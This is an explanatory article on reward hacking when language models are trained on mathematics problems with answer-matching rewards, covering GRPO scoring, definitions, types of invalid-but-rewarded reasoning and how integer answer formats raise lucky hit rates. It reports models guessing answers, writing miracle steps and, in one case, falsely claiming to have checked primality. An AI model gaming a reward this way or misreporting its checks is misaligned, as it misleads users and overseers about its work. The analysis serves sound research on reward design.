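# Correct answers from invalid reasoning: reward hacking in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers

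## How answer-matching rewards train a model on mathematics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the model writes out a solution, and the program usually extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored reference answer. The solution earns a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. Training then makes solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward.

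An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning that precedes it. For example, $7^{100}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. A valid solution observes that $7^4 = 2401$ leaves remainder 1 and that 100 is a multiple of 4. Another solution might claim that the remainders repeat every five powers, so $7^{100}$ leaves the same remainder as $7^0 = 1$. This rule is false because it gives 1 for $7^{105}$, where the remainder is 2. But it gives the correct answer for $7^{100}$, so the solution earns the same reward as the valid one. A solution with a correct final answer and invalid reasoning is called a false positive. Researchers want to know how often models produce false positives and whether training on outcome rewards makes them more common.

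### One training step

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide the procedure into sampling, scoring, normalization and update.

In the sampling stage, the model receives one problem and writes several independent solutions. The solutions differ because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems at every training step.

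To score a response, a program first finds the final answer in the text, then compares it with the reference answer and returns the reward. DeepSeek-AI required the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. For grade-school word problems, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, took the last number in the response as the answer. For competition problems, they looked for the answer in three ways because models often didn't follow the requested format. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward for placing the reasoning between set markers, but this reward depended only on where the reasoning appeared in the response.

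Normalization turns the rewards into scores that say how each solution did relative to the others for the same problem. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a group of G solutions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the score of solution i, its "advantage", is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a weak model writes eight solutions to the $7^{100}$ problem and only one of them ends on 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct solution therefore gets a score of about +2.65 and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tabulates these values and gives the general rule: with k correct solutions out of N, each correct one scores $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$ and each incorrect one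 $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$. Rare successes thus get the largest scores. A single correct solution scores 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64, while in an evenly split group every correct solution scores 1. (Some derivations, such as that in *SPPO* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, with N − 1 in the denominator. The scores in the group of eight are then 2.47 and −0.35.)

The update adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions with positive scores more probable and solutions with negative scores less probable. A clip limits how much changing a probability can improve the training objective in one update, and there is usually also a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Neither the clip nor the penalty depends on whether the reasoning is valid.

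Every token in a solution gets the solution's score. If the only solution in the group of eight with a correct answer contains the false rule about powers, the sentence stating that rule gets +2.65, as does the final answer. If one of the seven failures contains a sound argument but makes an arithmetic mistake in the last line, the sound argument gets −0.38.

Such crude credit can work because the errors partly cancel. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 0 and 1 the GRPO update on one problem equals

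$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the rewarded solutions more likely, $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average for the unrewarded solutions, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Steps that appear equally often in rewarded and unrewarded solutions tend to cancel in the difference, while a step that appears more often in rewarded solutions gains probability. Training therefore reinforces a valid method that usually succeeds, but it also reinforces a false rule whenever that rule reaches the right answer more often than the alternatives the model sampled.

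Under this formula, σ is zero when all eight solutions are correct or all eight are wrong, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If all eight answers are correct but three rest on broken arguments, training does not discourage those arguments. From the recorded solve rates of about 215,000 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. In a mixed group, valid solutions and false positives get the same positive score, so the reward does not favor one over the other there either.

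Two popular variants of GRPO change the calculation but leave the reward itself unchanged. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which gives the lone correct solution 0.875 and the others −0.125. DAPO discards groups whose solutions all receive the same reward and samples more problems to replace them.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) proved in an idealized analysis that GRPO makes a model more likely to succeed than the reference model, where success means a reward of 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the proof holds for any reward with two values, so GRPO amplifies whatever the checking program accepts.

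### Where the method came from

The parts of RLVR were introduced separately. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO in February 2024, mainly to save memory. The standard algorithm of the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with the average reward of the group. The first GRPO runs took their rewards from a reward model, a neural network trained to score solutions, rather than from matching answers directly.

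Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI named the method in November 2024. They replaced the reward model with a fixed function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and trained with PPO. They credited earlier work with using answer matching in mathematics. Their contribution was to make it one stage of a general training recipe, alongside tasks such as following precise formatting instructions. The gains were modest. Their smallest model went from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K, the grade-school benchmark, and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on MATH, the competition benchmark.

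DeepSeek-AI combined GRPO with answer matching on a much larger scale in January 2025, and its results made the method popular. During this training, which used no human-written solutions, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now build on this approach.

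Answer matching appealed to researchers partly because it looked hard to game. DeepSeek-AI refused to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored final answers or individual steps, because it had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training. A long training run gives a model many chances to find answers that a neural reward model scores wrongly, and comparing two numbers leaves much less room for such errors. Gupta and Joshi show how confident some researchers were, citing a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking and a paper by Cui and colleagues that calls exact answer matching unhackable.

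This claim is largely sound for answers, since fluent prose will not make a working comparison accept 3 when the reference is 1. But it doesn't cover the reasoning, which is where *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) locates the weakness of RLVR. A program that examines only the last line cannot distinguish a rigorous deduction from a guess with an invented justification when both end in the same answer.

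### What counts as reward hacking

Technical definitions of reward hacking do not require the model to have a plan. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It involves a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy reward, which training optimizes. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The pair is "hackable" if some change in the model's behavior would raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward. The definition does not depend on what the model knows, wants or represents, so it covers a model that stumbles on a false rule and repeats it because the rule earned reward.

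Hackability in this sense is almost unavoidable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all randomized policies are allowed (a policy is a way of choosing outputs), two rewards are unhackable only when one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. An outcome reward and a reward for valid reasoning meet neither condition. The theorem shows only that the reward allows the bad behavior, which training may not produce.

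Later definitions of reward hacking differ in how bad the outcome must be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when the true reward falls below the starting policy's. Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as a systematic shift of probability toward outputs that score well on the proxy but badly on the true objective.

The difference between the two definitions matters for mathematics. A model might at first solve 20 percent of problems validly and get another 5 percent right by invalid reasoning, then reach 30 and 25 percent after training. Valid solutions have become more common, so this is not reward hacking by the *Correlated Proxies* definition. Yet 45 percent of the model's correct answers now come from invalid reasoning, up from 20 percent. Wang and colleagues' description arguably covers this case, and it is more useful for deciding how far to trust a correct answer.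 If valid solutions had instead fallen to 15 percent while invalid ones with correct answers increased, both definitions would apply.

### Right answers or valid reasoning

All these definitions start from a given true reward. In mathematics the designer has to choose it, and whether a false positive counts as an error depends on that choice. Gupta and Joshi note that the intended reward is usually the correctness of the final answer, and that "this is already a choice".

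DeepSeek-AI explicitly chose to reward correct final answers and place no constraints on the reasoning. It hypothesized that reasoning patterns prescribed by humans might keep a model from finding better ones. On this view, the reward worked as intended when it accepted the lucky solution to the $7^{100}$ problem, because the final answer, 1, was correct. The false rule behind that solution will fail on $7^{105}$, and over enough varied problems a bad method should earn less reward than a good one. This is the best argument for outcome rewards. It is a strong one, but how strong depends on how often invalid reasoning reaches the correct answer and whether the model finds a valid method that earns more reward.

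A designer who wants valid reasoning has to ask for it. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check solutions in mathematics and engineering, includes training runs with a reward of the form

$$R = \mathbb{I}(O) \cdot \mathbb{I}(C)$$

The first factor is 1 if the final answer matches the reference. The second is 1 if a verifier judges the reasoning logically sound and consistent with the result. A solution that relies on the false rule about powers therefore gets no reward. This reward requires a verifier that can judge an argument. In practice that means another model, which is the kind of learned evaluator DeepSeek-AI wanted to avoid. A reward that depends on the written reasoning, whether step by step or as a whole, is called a process reward.

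Even under this stricter reward, a model might recall from its training data that the answer is 1 and then write a flawless derivation of it. The answer would be right and the argument valid, but the model would not have used the argument to reach the answer. Comparing answers shows whether the answer is correct, and a careful reader can check whether the written argument is valid. Whether the model relied on that argument depends on what happened inside the model, which the text alone may not reveal.

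### False positives and checker errors

Researchers use "false positive" in two senses, and confusing them makes results look contradictory. For Rad and colleagues, a false positive is an incorrect solution that receives a reward. Their main example is a faulty program that passes because the tests miss the fault. In that sense, the lucky solution to the $7^{100}$ problem is not a false positive, since its answer is correct and the checking program correctly accepted it. Gupta and Joshi mostly use the term the same way, but add that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer from flawed steps is also a false positive.

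A checker error occurs when the answer-checking program incorrectly accepts or rejects an answer. A program that compares strings, for example, may reject "0.5" because it doesn't match "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger.

| Final answer | Written reasoning | Reward | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | 1 | Valid solution |
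| Correct | Invalid | 1 | False positive |
| Correct | Valid or invalid | 0 | Checker error |
| Wrong | Valid or invalid | 1 | Checker error |
| Wrong | Valid or invalid | 0 | Ordinary failure |

Better parsing, or a better test of whether two expressions are equal, can remove checker errors. These improvements don't reduce false positives, because in those cases the program has already judged the answer correctly. Even when the rate of checker error is low, someone has to grade the reasoning to find out how many of the accepted solutions contain a valid argument.

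## How invalid reasoning arrives at a correct answer

The false rule about powers of 7 gave the correct remainder by luck, but an invalid argument can also reach the correct answer for less accidental reasons. Yuan and colleagues (2025) sorted such arguments into six types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They studied a small model they had trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about four billion parameters, using 200 steps of PPO on about 9,000 problems with an outcome reward.

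They drew 170 problems from four collections: 30 from the 2024 AIME, 40 from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (the easier contests that lead to the AIME), 50 from MATH and 50 from OlympiadBench. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, 680 in all. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro compared these with reference solutions, reported the errors and drafted a list of error types from its reports. Four PhD students with substantial training in mathematics then used web search and language models to help them decide whether each solution was a false positive. They assigned it to a draft type, or to "other" with an explanation, and the final list took those explanations into account. The team dropped five problems, one because it depended on a diagram and four because the annotators could not judge the solutions with confidence.

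| Type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The solution does not check a condition that a step requires | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | A wrong method happens to give the correct number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | A few cases take the place of a general proof | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The correct result appears without a derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | An unproved assumption happens to hold | 18 |
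| Outcome irrelevance | An error cancels out or does not affect the answer | 15 |

These counts add up to 131, but another table in the paper, comparing human and automatic judgments, lists 152 human-identified false positives for the same model. The counts are therefore best read as rough proportions.

### The six types

**Inductive overgeneralization.** A solution might check that $n^2 + n$ is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and conclude that it is even for every n. The conclusion is true, because $n^2 + n = n(n+1)$ and one of two consecutive integers is always even, but three cases do not prove it. The same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that $n^2 + n + 41$ is always prime, since it is prime for every n from 0 to 39 but equals $41^2$ at n = 40.

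Sometimes the proof a model omits is short. Yuan and colleagues gave stronger models a problem about a triangular array in which each row begins and ends with 1 and every interior entry is 1 more than the sum of the two entries above it. The task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet found by enumeration that the function they were tracking takes the same value at 21 as at 1, and declared it periodic without proof. Proving that the last digit of the row sum is periodic takes only two sentences. The sum of row n is twice the previous sum plus n − 2, so its last digit depends only on the last digits of the previous sum and of n. Rows 1 and 21 agree in the last digits of both the sum and the row number, so the last digit of the sum repeats every 20 rows, and row 2023 has the same one as row 3, which is 5.

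An error in a solution doesn't affect the final answer if a later step removes it. For example, a solution may find x = −5 instead of 5 and still be marked correct if the final answer is |x|. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) includes an example from a model's actual output. In the problem, Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model subtracted in the wrong order and got −30 pages per hour. It then dropped the minus sign, divided the remaining 120 pages by 30, and correctly answered that Jo needs 4 hours to finish. Two errors can also cancel each other.

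A solution can ignore a condition that an operation requires and still reach the correct answer. Dividing both sides of $x^2 = 2x$ by $x$ requires $x$ to be nonzero, so it discards the solution $x = 0$ and leaves only $x = 2$. The answer is still correct if the task is to find the largest solution, but not if the task is to count the solutions. Similarly, replacing $\log(x^2)$ with $2 \log x$ requires $x$ to be positive.

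This is the largest of the six groups, and it may include some valid arguments. Yuan and colleagues' instructions to their automatic judge list the logarithm step as an error even when the equation already contains $\log x$, which forces x to be positive. In that case the step is valid, and the solution only omits the reason.

**Unverified assumptions.** Suppose the task is to find the largest area of a triangle with perimeter 12. A solution that assumes without proof that the triangle is equilateral gets sides of 4 and the correct area, $4\sqrt{3}$, because the equilateral triangle does have the largest area for a given perimeter. But assuming symmetry gives the wrong answer for the largest value of $a^2 + b^2$ when a and b are nonnegative and add up to 2. Setting a = b = 1 gives 2, which is the smallest possible value. The largest is 4, at a = 2 and b = 0.

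Whether a solution makes an assumption depends partly on how one reads the problem. In a problem about two rectangles with the corners D, E, C and F on one line, the annotators faulted all four leading models they tested for not considering the possible orders of these points. If the rectangles lie on opposite sides of the line, the order as written gives 104 for the length CE, and the order E, F, D, C gives 294. The verdict is harsh, because many contestants would take the listed order as given.

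Invalid reasoning can reach a correct answer by numerical coincidence. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. Apart from trivial cases, this works for only four two-digit fractions smaller than 1: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Crossing out the 3s in 13/34 also leaves 1/4, but 13/34 is about 0.38. In a less artificial example, the required answer was the sum of a probability's numerator and denominator. A model calculated the probability as 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the sum is 29 for both fractions.

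The model trained on outcome rewards reached a correct answer through a subtler coincidence. In the problem, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model mistook each of the three moves for a whole application, so it undid the process twice instead of six times. Two applications return every point to its starting position, so undoing two has the same effect as undoing six. The model's answer, (−7, −1), was therefore correct, although its solution never mentioned that the process repeats.

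Yuan and colleagues trained a second model with a reward for the reasoning. It solved this problem by proving that two applications cancel, then miscalculated one point in an optional check at the end. They class this solution as a false positive too, under outcome irrelevance. A count of false positives therefore doesn't distinguish between the two solutions, although deleting the check would leave a complete proof and the first solution would have to be rewritten from the beginning.

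In a **miracle step**, the correct result appears after reasoning that does not lead to it. In one solution, the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and continued on the next line with the correct value, x = 73. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized such answers, partly because it could often produce them when it was not allowed to write any reasoning, though they describe the link as a correlation. If they are right, the written derivation contributed little to the answer.

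One problem can attract several of these faults. Yuan and colleagues asked leading models how many pairs of positive real numbers satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab$$

The correct answer is 1. A valid proof starts from the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least $2\sqrt{2a} \cdot 4\sqrt{b} \cdot 2\sqrt{2ab} = 32ab$. Equality requires the two terms in every bracket to be equal, so a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude-4-Sonnet, GPT-5 and o4-mini all answered 1, but their reasoning was invalid. Claude-4-Sonnet found this pair by trial, failed to find others and declared it the only one. GPT-5 ignored the possibility of a zero denominator while simplifying, and o4-mini made an error in a substitution.

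### Three faults in one solution

The main example in Yuan and colleagues' paper combines three of the types in a single solution. The problem is to find all pairs of functions f and g from the positive integers to the positive integers such that, for every n,

$$g^{f(n)}(n) + f^{g(n)+1}(n) = 1 + f(n+1) - g(n+1)$$

An exponent on a function here means repeated application, so $f^2(n)$ is f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

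After two failed attempts, the model wrote down these two functions without deriving them (the miracle step). It then checked the equation only for n = 1 and declared that the functions were the solution for all n (inductive overgeneralization). Finally, it calculated $f^2(n)$ as $n^2$. This was wrong, because f(n) = n and applying f twice gives n again, but the error did not change the final answer.

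The last two faults are connected. With the correct value, both sides of the equation equal n + 1, but the model's value makes the left side $n^2 + 1$. The two expressions agree at n = 1, so the one case the model checked could not reveal the error. At n = 2, the left side would have been 5 and the right side 3.

Even a perfect check would have left out most of the problem, because it would show only that this pair works. The hard part is to show that no other pair does. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Problem Shortlist with Solutions* (2011), which lists the problem as A4, does this in about a page. Every value of g is at least 1, so the equation implies

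$$f\big(f^{g(n)}(n)\big) < f(n+1)$$

If f took its smallest value at some x greater than 1, the inequality with n = x − 1 would give a smaller value of f, which is impossible. So f takes its smallest value only at 1. Repeating the argument for the next smallest value, and so on, shows that f(n) = n for every n. The original equation then reduces to $g^n(n) + g(n+1) = 2$. Both terms are positive integers, so both equal 1, and g is 1 everywhere.

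The model's solution contains none of this.

### Shortcuts around the intended method

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how leading models solve hard benchmark problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, to find out whether a correct answer demonstrates the ability that a problem is meant to test. They call a solution a "hack" if its answer is correct but it uses a shortcut in place of that ability at an essential step. A shortcut is a strategy outside the methods that experts accept for the problem. Experts may accept several methods besides the one in the reference solution.

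They analyzed solutions manually and named five such strategies. They put other shortcuts, such as solving an easier problem without saying so, in a catch-all category.

- In numerical search, the model closes in on the answer by repeated calculation, for example by testing values near a root of a quadratic equation when it should derive the exact roots.
- In enumeration, it tries candidates one after another, often stopping at the first that fits.
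- In pattern guessing, it extends a rule from a few cases. One model listed 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 as the first terms of a sequence. From the tenth term, 16, it guessed that the formula involved multiples of the golden ratio, about 1.618.
- In formula guessing, it states a formula that it should derive. Asked for the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, a model wrote that the maximum for 2m points "is known to be" $2m^2 - 2m + 2$, checked this for 4, 6 and 8 points and substituted.
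- In answer guessing, it proposes a plausible answer and checks only that it is consistent with the given conditions. One model announced "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before doing so.

Among 405 mathematics solutions that a panel of language models flagged as hacks, formula guessing accounted for 44 percent and answer guessing for 25 percent. Numerical search, pattern guessing and enumeration each accounted for less than 10 percent. These shares are uncertain because judges agree much better on whether a solution uses a shortcut than on which shortcut it uses. Of 67 solutions that both a human expert and an earlier automatic judge flagged, they put only 48 percent in the same category.

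None of the five strategies is always illegitimate. Ren and colleagues apply three tests to decide:

- *Targeted crux*: the shortcut replaces an essential step that the problem is meant to test. Guessing an incidental value along the way does not count.
- *Capability bypass*: the strategy avoids the intended ability instead of exercising it in another way. Differing from the reference solution is not enough.
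- *Derivational support*: the reasoning does not independently establish the answer. It may show only that a candidate satisfies some of the conditions.

Only the last test concerns validity. Suppose the task is to find every real x with $x^3 + x = 10$. Trying x = 2 works, since 8 + 2 = 10, but a solution that stops there has not excluded other values. Adding that $x^3 + x$ always increases with x, and so equals 10 only once, completes the proof. For $2^x = x^2$, trying positive integers turns up 2 and 4, but no argument can exclude all other values, because the equation has another root near −0.77.

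Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with two chemistry solutions that both test candidate compounds. In one, the model derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked all the stated conditions and used the equation to rule out other candidates. In the other, it recalled thallium sulfate and checked only that the compound is 81 percent metal. The answer was correct because thallium carbonate (87 percent) and thallium nitrate (77 percent) fail this check, but the model never calculated their percentages. Ren and colleagues grade partly on whether the derivation or the candidate comes first. This is a sensible way to grade a text, but a model could recall an answer without writing it down and then write the derivation first.

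### Six consecutive primes

In the main mathematics case that Ren and colleagues discuss, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number N. The model estimated the primes' size from the sixth root of N, about 200,162.3. It tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, then found the correct six primes by multiplying candidate sequences until one gave exactly N.

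Ren and colleagues count this as a hack that meets all three of their criteria. In their view, the search replaced the central step, did not use the intended number-theoretic ability, and checked only that the candidate matched the given product.

Every integer greater than 1 has exactly one factorization into primes, apart from the order of the factors, so if six primes multiply to N, no other set of primes does. The model found its candidates by searching, but checking that their product is N is enough to verify the answer, which makes the objection about verification hard to accept.

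This conclusion depends on the calculations being correct, and a model's written claim to have checked something is weak evidence that it did. Elsewhere in the same study, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number is $23^2 \times 1867$. The automatic judge accepted the claim, and a human expert found the error by doing the arithmetic. In the six-primes problem, the primality checks are unnecessary if one trusts the problem's statement that N is a product of six consecutive primes. Those primes must all be in the thousands or larger, so a product of two or more of them would be far above 200,200. Any divisor of N between 200,130 and 200,200 must therefore be one of the six primes. Six different numbers in that range must be the required primes, provided that multiplying them exactly gives N.

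The other objections depend on what the problem is meant to test. If its author wanted to test number theory, a successful search is poor evidence of that ability, and a benchmark designer has good reason to record it separately. But the case study does not describe the derivation the model should have given, and estimating the size of the primes before searching nearby seems a reasonable approach. Whether experts would accept this method is a matter of judgment, unlike whether it proves the answer.

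### Invalid or only unintended

A solution can be criticized because its argument does not establish the answer, or because it establishes the answer by a method the problem's author did not want. Yuan and colleagues make the first criticism, and they later required their scoring criteria for training to accept any valid method. Ren and colleagues combine the two criticisms, since their definition refers both to accepted methods and to a derivation that supports the answer.

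| Type or strategy | When the argument is invalid | When it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization, pattern guessing | The general rule rests on a few cases | The solution proves the rule or covers every case |
| Unverified assumptions | The answer depends on the unproved assumption | The solution proves the assumption |
| Neglected preconditions | Nothing guarantees the required condition | The problem already guarantees it, and the solution is only terse |
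| Outcome irrelevance | The derivation contains a false step | The error lies outside a complete proof |
| Numerical coincidence, miracle steps | Always, unless a separate valid proof follows | Only through that separate proof |
| Formula guessing | The formula is a conjecture | The formula is an established theorem, correctly applied |
| Answer guessing | Other answers remain possible | The solution rules them out |
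| Enumeration | The list of candidates is incomplete | The list is exhaustive, or the check is conclusive |
| Numerical search | The search does not exclude other answers, or gives an approximation where the task requires an exact value | A conclusive check follows, as with the six primes |

Only Ren and colleagues' strategies are open to the objection that the method was unintended, and this objection is separate from that of invalid reasoning only when the argument is valid, as in the last column. Even a valid exhaustive enumeration may be unwelcome in a problem meant to test algebra, and so may a correct citation of a theorem that the task was to derive.

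An experiment by Ren and colleagues gives some idea of how often reward hacks also contain invalid reasoning. They took 109 hacks and 117 clean solutions, all with correct answers, and ran a checker that looks for errors in individual steps without considering the overall strategy. It found no errors in 14.7 percent of the hacks but flagged local errors in 53 percent of the clean solutions, which supports their conclusion that hacking and step errors are different things. Many of the remaining 85 percent of hacks were probably invalid as well as unintended, although the checker may report too many errors, since it flagged about half of the clean solutions.

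A reward for valid reasoning should give 1 to the six-primes search if its arithmetic is correct, and 0 to the functional-equation solution. To penalize the search as well, a designer would have to specify which methods are acceptable for each problem. The search is a hack but not a false positive, so the hack rates Ren and colleagues report are not directly comparable with false-positive shares.

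## Why integer and other finite answer sets make it easier

An invalid argument earns a reward only if it reaches the reference answer, which is more likely when there are fewer possible answers. The hit rate, g, is the probability that an invalid argument reaches the reference answer. Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one of these at random would have a hit rate of 0.001.

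One such guess is nearly worthless, but models get many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With s = 0.001, this chance is 0.8 percent for 8 attempts and 64 percent for 1,024. Researchers sample on that scale to find out whether a model can solve a problem at all. They report Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples has the right answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which uses Pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR, warns that lucky answers in mathematics become more of a problem as k grows.

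The formula assumes that the guesses vary. A model that repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing from 1,024 attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared models before and after RLVR and found that final answers were less varied afterward in every comparison. At large k, lucky guesses therefore probably help the original model more than the RLVR-trained one.

Sampling is also a poor way to show that nobody could guess an answer. By a formula in the same paper, eight failures in a row show only that the success rate is below 31 percent, with 95 percent confidence. After 1,024 failures the limit is 0.29 percent, still almost three times the rate of blind guessing.

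### From 1,000 candidates to 50

A model that has read the problem can usually rule out some of the 1,000 possible answers. Suppose the problem is to find the last three digits of $3^{2026}$. The last digits of powers of 3 cycle through 3, 9, 7 and 1, so this one ends in 9. Every even power of 3 also leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Only 50 numbers from 0 to 999 meet both conditions, namely 9, 29, 49 and so on up to 989. A model that stops here and picks one of them at random has a 2% chance of being correct. Both deductions are valid, but they don't determine the correct answer, which is 329.

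At g = 0.02, the chance that at least one sample matches the answer is about 15 percent with eight samples and 28 percent with 16.

A model can also guess better if it knows roughly how large answers tend to be. Yuan and colleagues print ten randomly chosen answers from the 2024 AIME: 33, 23, 116, 809, 197, 385, 371, 601, 25 and 55. Four of them are below 100, compared with the one expected if answers were evenly spread. Ten answers are too few to estimate the true proportion, but if 40 percent of AIME answers were below 100, a model that always guessed in that range would be right 0.4 percent of the time, four times as often as with a blind guess.

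The hit rate therefore depends on the model as well as on the answer format. Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to a correct answer only 7 percent of the time. The accuracy and hack rates they report for Claude Opus 4.7 imply about 43 percent on largely the same problems. These percentages are only a rough guide to g, because some shortcuts are valid and the two models took them on different problems. Still, the answer format was the same for both models, so it is hard to attribute a sixfold difference to it.

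### The share of rewarded solutions that are false positives

How much a given hit rate matters depends on how often the model solves the problem properly. Let v be the probability that a response contains a valid derivation, and h the probability that the checking program marks a valid response correct. A response is then valid and rewarded with probability vh, and invalid and rewarded with probability (1 − v)g. The false-positive share is the second quantity divided by the sum of both:

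$$\text{false-positive share} = \frac{(1-v)\,g}{vh + (1-v)\,g}$$

The table gives this share for h = 1, when the program accepts every valid solution.

| Chance of a valid derivation (v) | g = 0.001 (blind guess among 1,000) | g = 0.02 (guess among 50) | g = 0.5 (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 2% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 15% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 66% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

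If invalid attempts reach the correct answer at a hit rate of 0.02, false positives make up about 2% of correct answers on a problem the model validly solves half the time, but about two thirds on one it solves once in a hundred attempts. In general, they outnumber valid solutions when the hit rate g exceeds v/(1 − v), where v is the fraction of attempts that are valid solutions. This threshold is close to v when v is small, so even a low hit rate can be enough on hard problems.

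An average over a dataset can hide a high share of false positives on hard problems. If half the problems have v = 0.5, the other half have v = 0.01, and g is 0.02 throughout, false positives make up 66 percent of rewarded solutions on the hard problems but only 5.5 percent overall, because the easy problems supply most of the rewards. GRPO weights rewarded solutions unequally, giving a lone lucky answer to a hard problem a larger score than one of many correct solutions to an easy problem.

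The formula treats v and g as independent, but in practice they are linked. A model that understands a problem well enough to sometimes solve it can probably also narrow down the answer when it fails, while on a problem far beyond its ability it may only be able to guess blindly. The contrast between easy and hard problems may therefore be weaker than in the table.

### Why dataset builders choose integers

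Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, took their training problems from the web and competition sites. The answers came as expressions, formulas and numbers, and it is hard to write rules that parse all of these correctly. A parser that rejects correct answers lowers h and withholds rewards from valid solutions. Following the AIME, the team selected problems and converted their answers to integers, which a program can compare without a formula parser.

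A language model converted the problems. It identified the form of the original answer, rewrote the problem to ask for an integer, and solved the rewritten problem. Yu and colleagues judged the results satisfactory in most cases. The dataset has about 17,000 problems. Training on it raised the 2024 AIME score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from almost 0 to 50 percent.

Their worked example asks for the smallest possible x when

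$$x^2 + y^2 - 22x - 16y + 113 = 0$$

The original answer is $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The rewritten problem gives the form of the answer, $k - m\sqrt{n}$, and the solver has to find $k + m + n$, which is $11 + 2 + 6 = 19$.

The original answer, $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$ (about 6.1), is wrong. Completing the squares turns the equation into $(x-11)^2 + (y-8)^2 = 72$, a circle of radius $6\sqrt{2}$, so the smallest $x$ is $11 - 6\sqrt{2}$ (about 2.5). Both answers convert to 19, because 11 + 2 + 6 and 11 + 6 + 2 have the same sum. The conversion therefore accidentally fixed the reference answer, since a program comparing the two expressions would have rejected the correct one. But it also gives full reward to a solution that makes this particular error in the radius. There are 153 ordered triples of positive integers that add up to 19.

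The same thing happened in the earlier case, where the wrong probability 9/20 and the right one 7/22 both gave the sum 29. If a model would have written the same expression either way, asking for the sum can add wrong expressions that match the correct answer but cannot remove any.

The conversion also does not remove every checker error. The rewritten problem does not require n to be free of square factors, so $6\sqrt{2}$ could also be written as $3\sqrt{8}$ or $\sqrt{72}$. A model could therefore justify answering 22 or 84, and the program would reject both.

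An example with invented but plausible numbers shows what builders gain and lose by using integer answers. Suppose that with expressions as answers, the program accepts 80 percent of valid solutions and the hit rate is 0.001. With integers, it accepts all valid solutions, but the hit rate rises to 0.02. On a problem with v = 0.5, switching to integers raises the proportion of responses that are valid and rewarded from 40 to 50 percent and the false-positive share from 0.1 to 2 percent, which is a worthwhile trade. On a problem with v = 0.01, the proportion that are valid and rewarded rises only from 0.8 to 1 percent, while the false-positive share rises from 11 to 66 percent.

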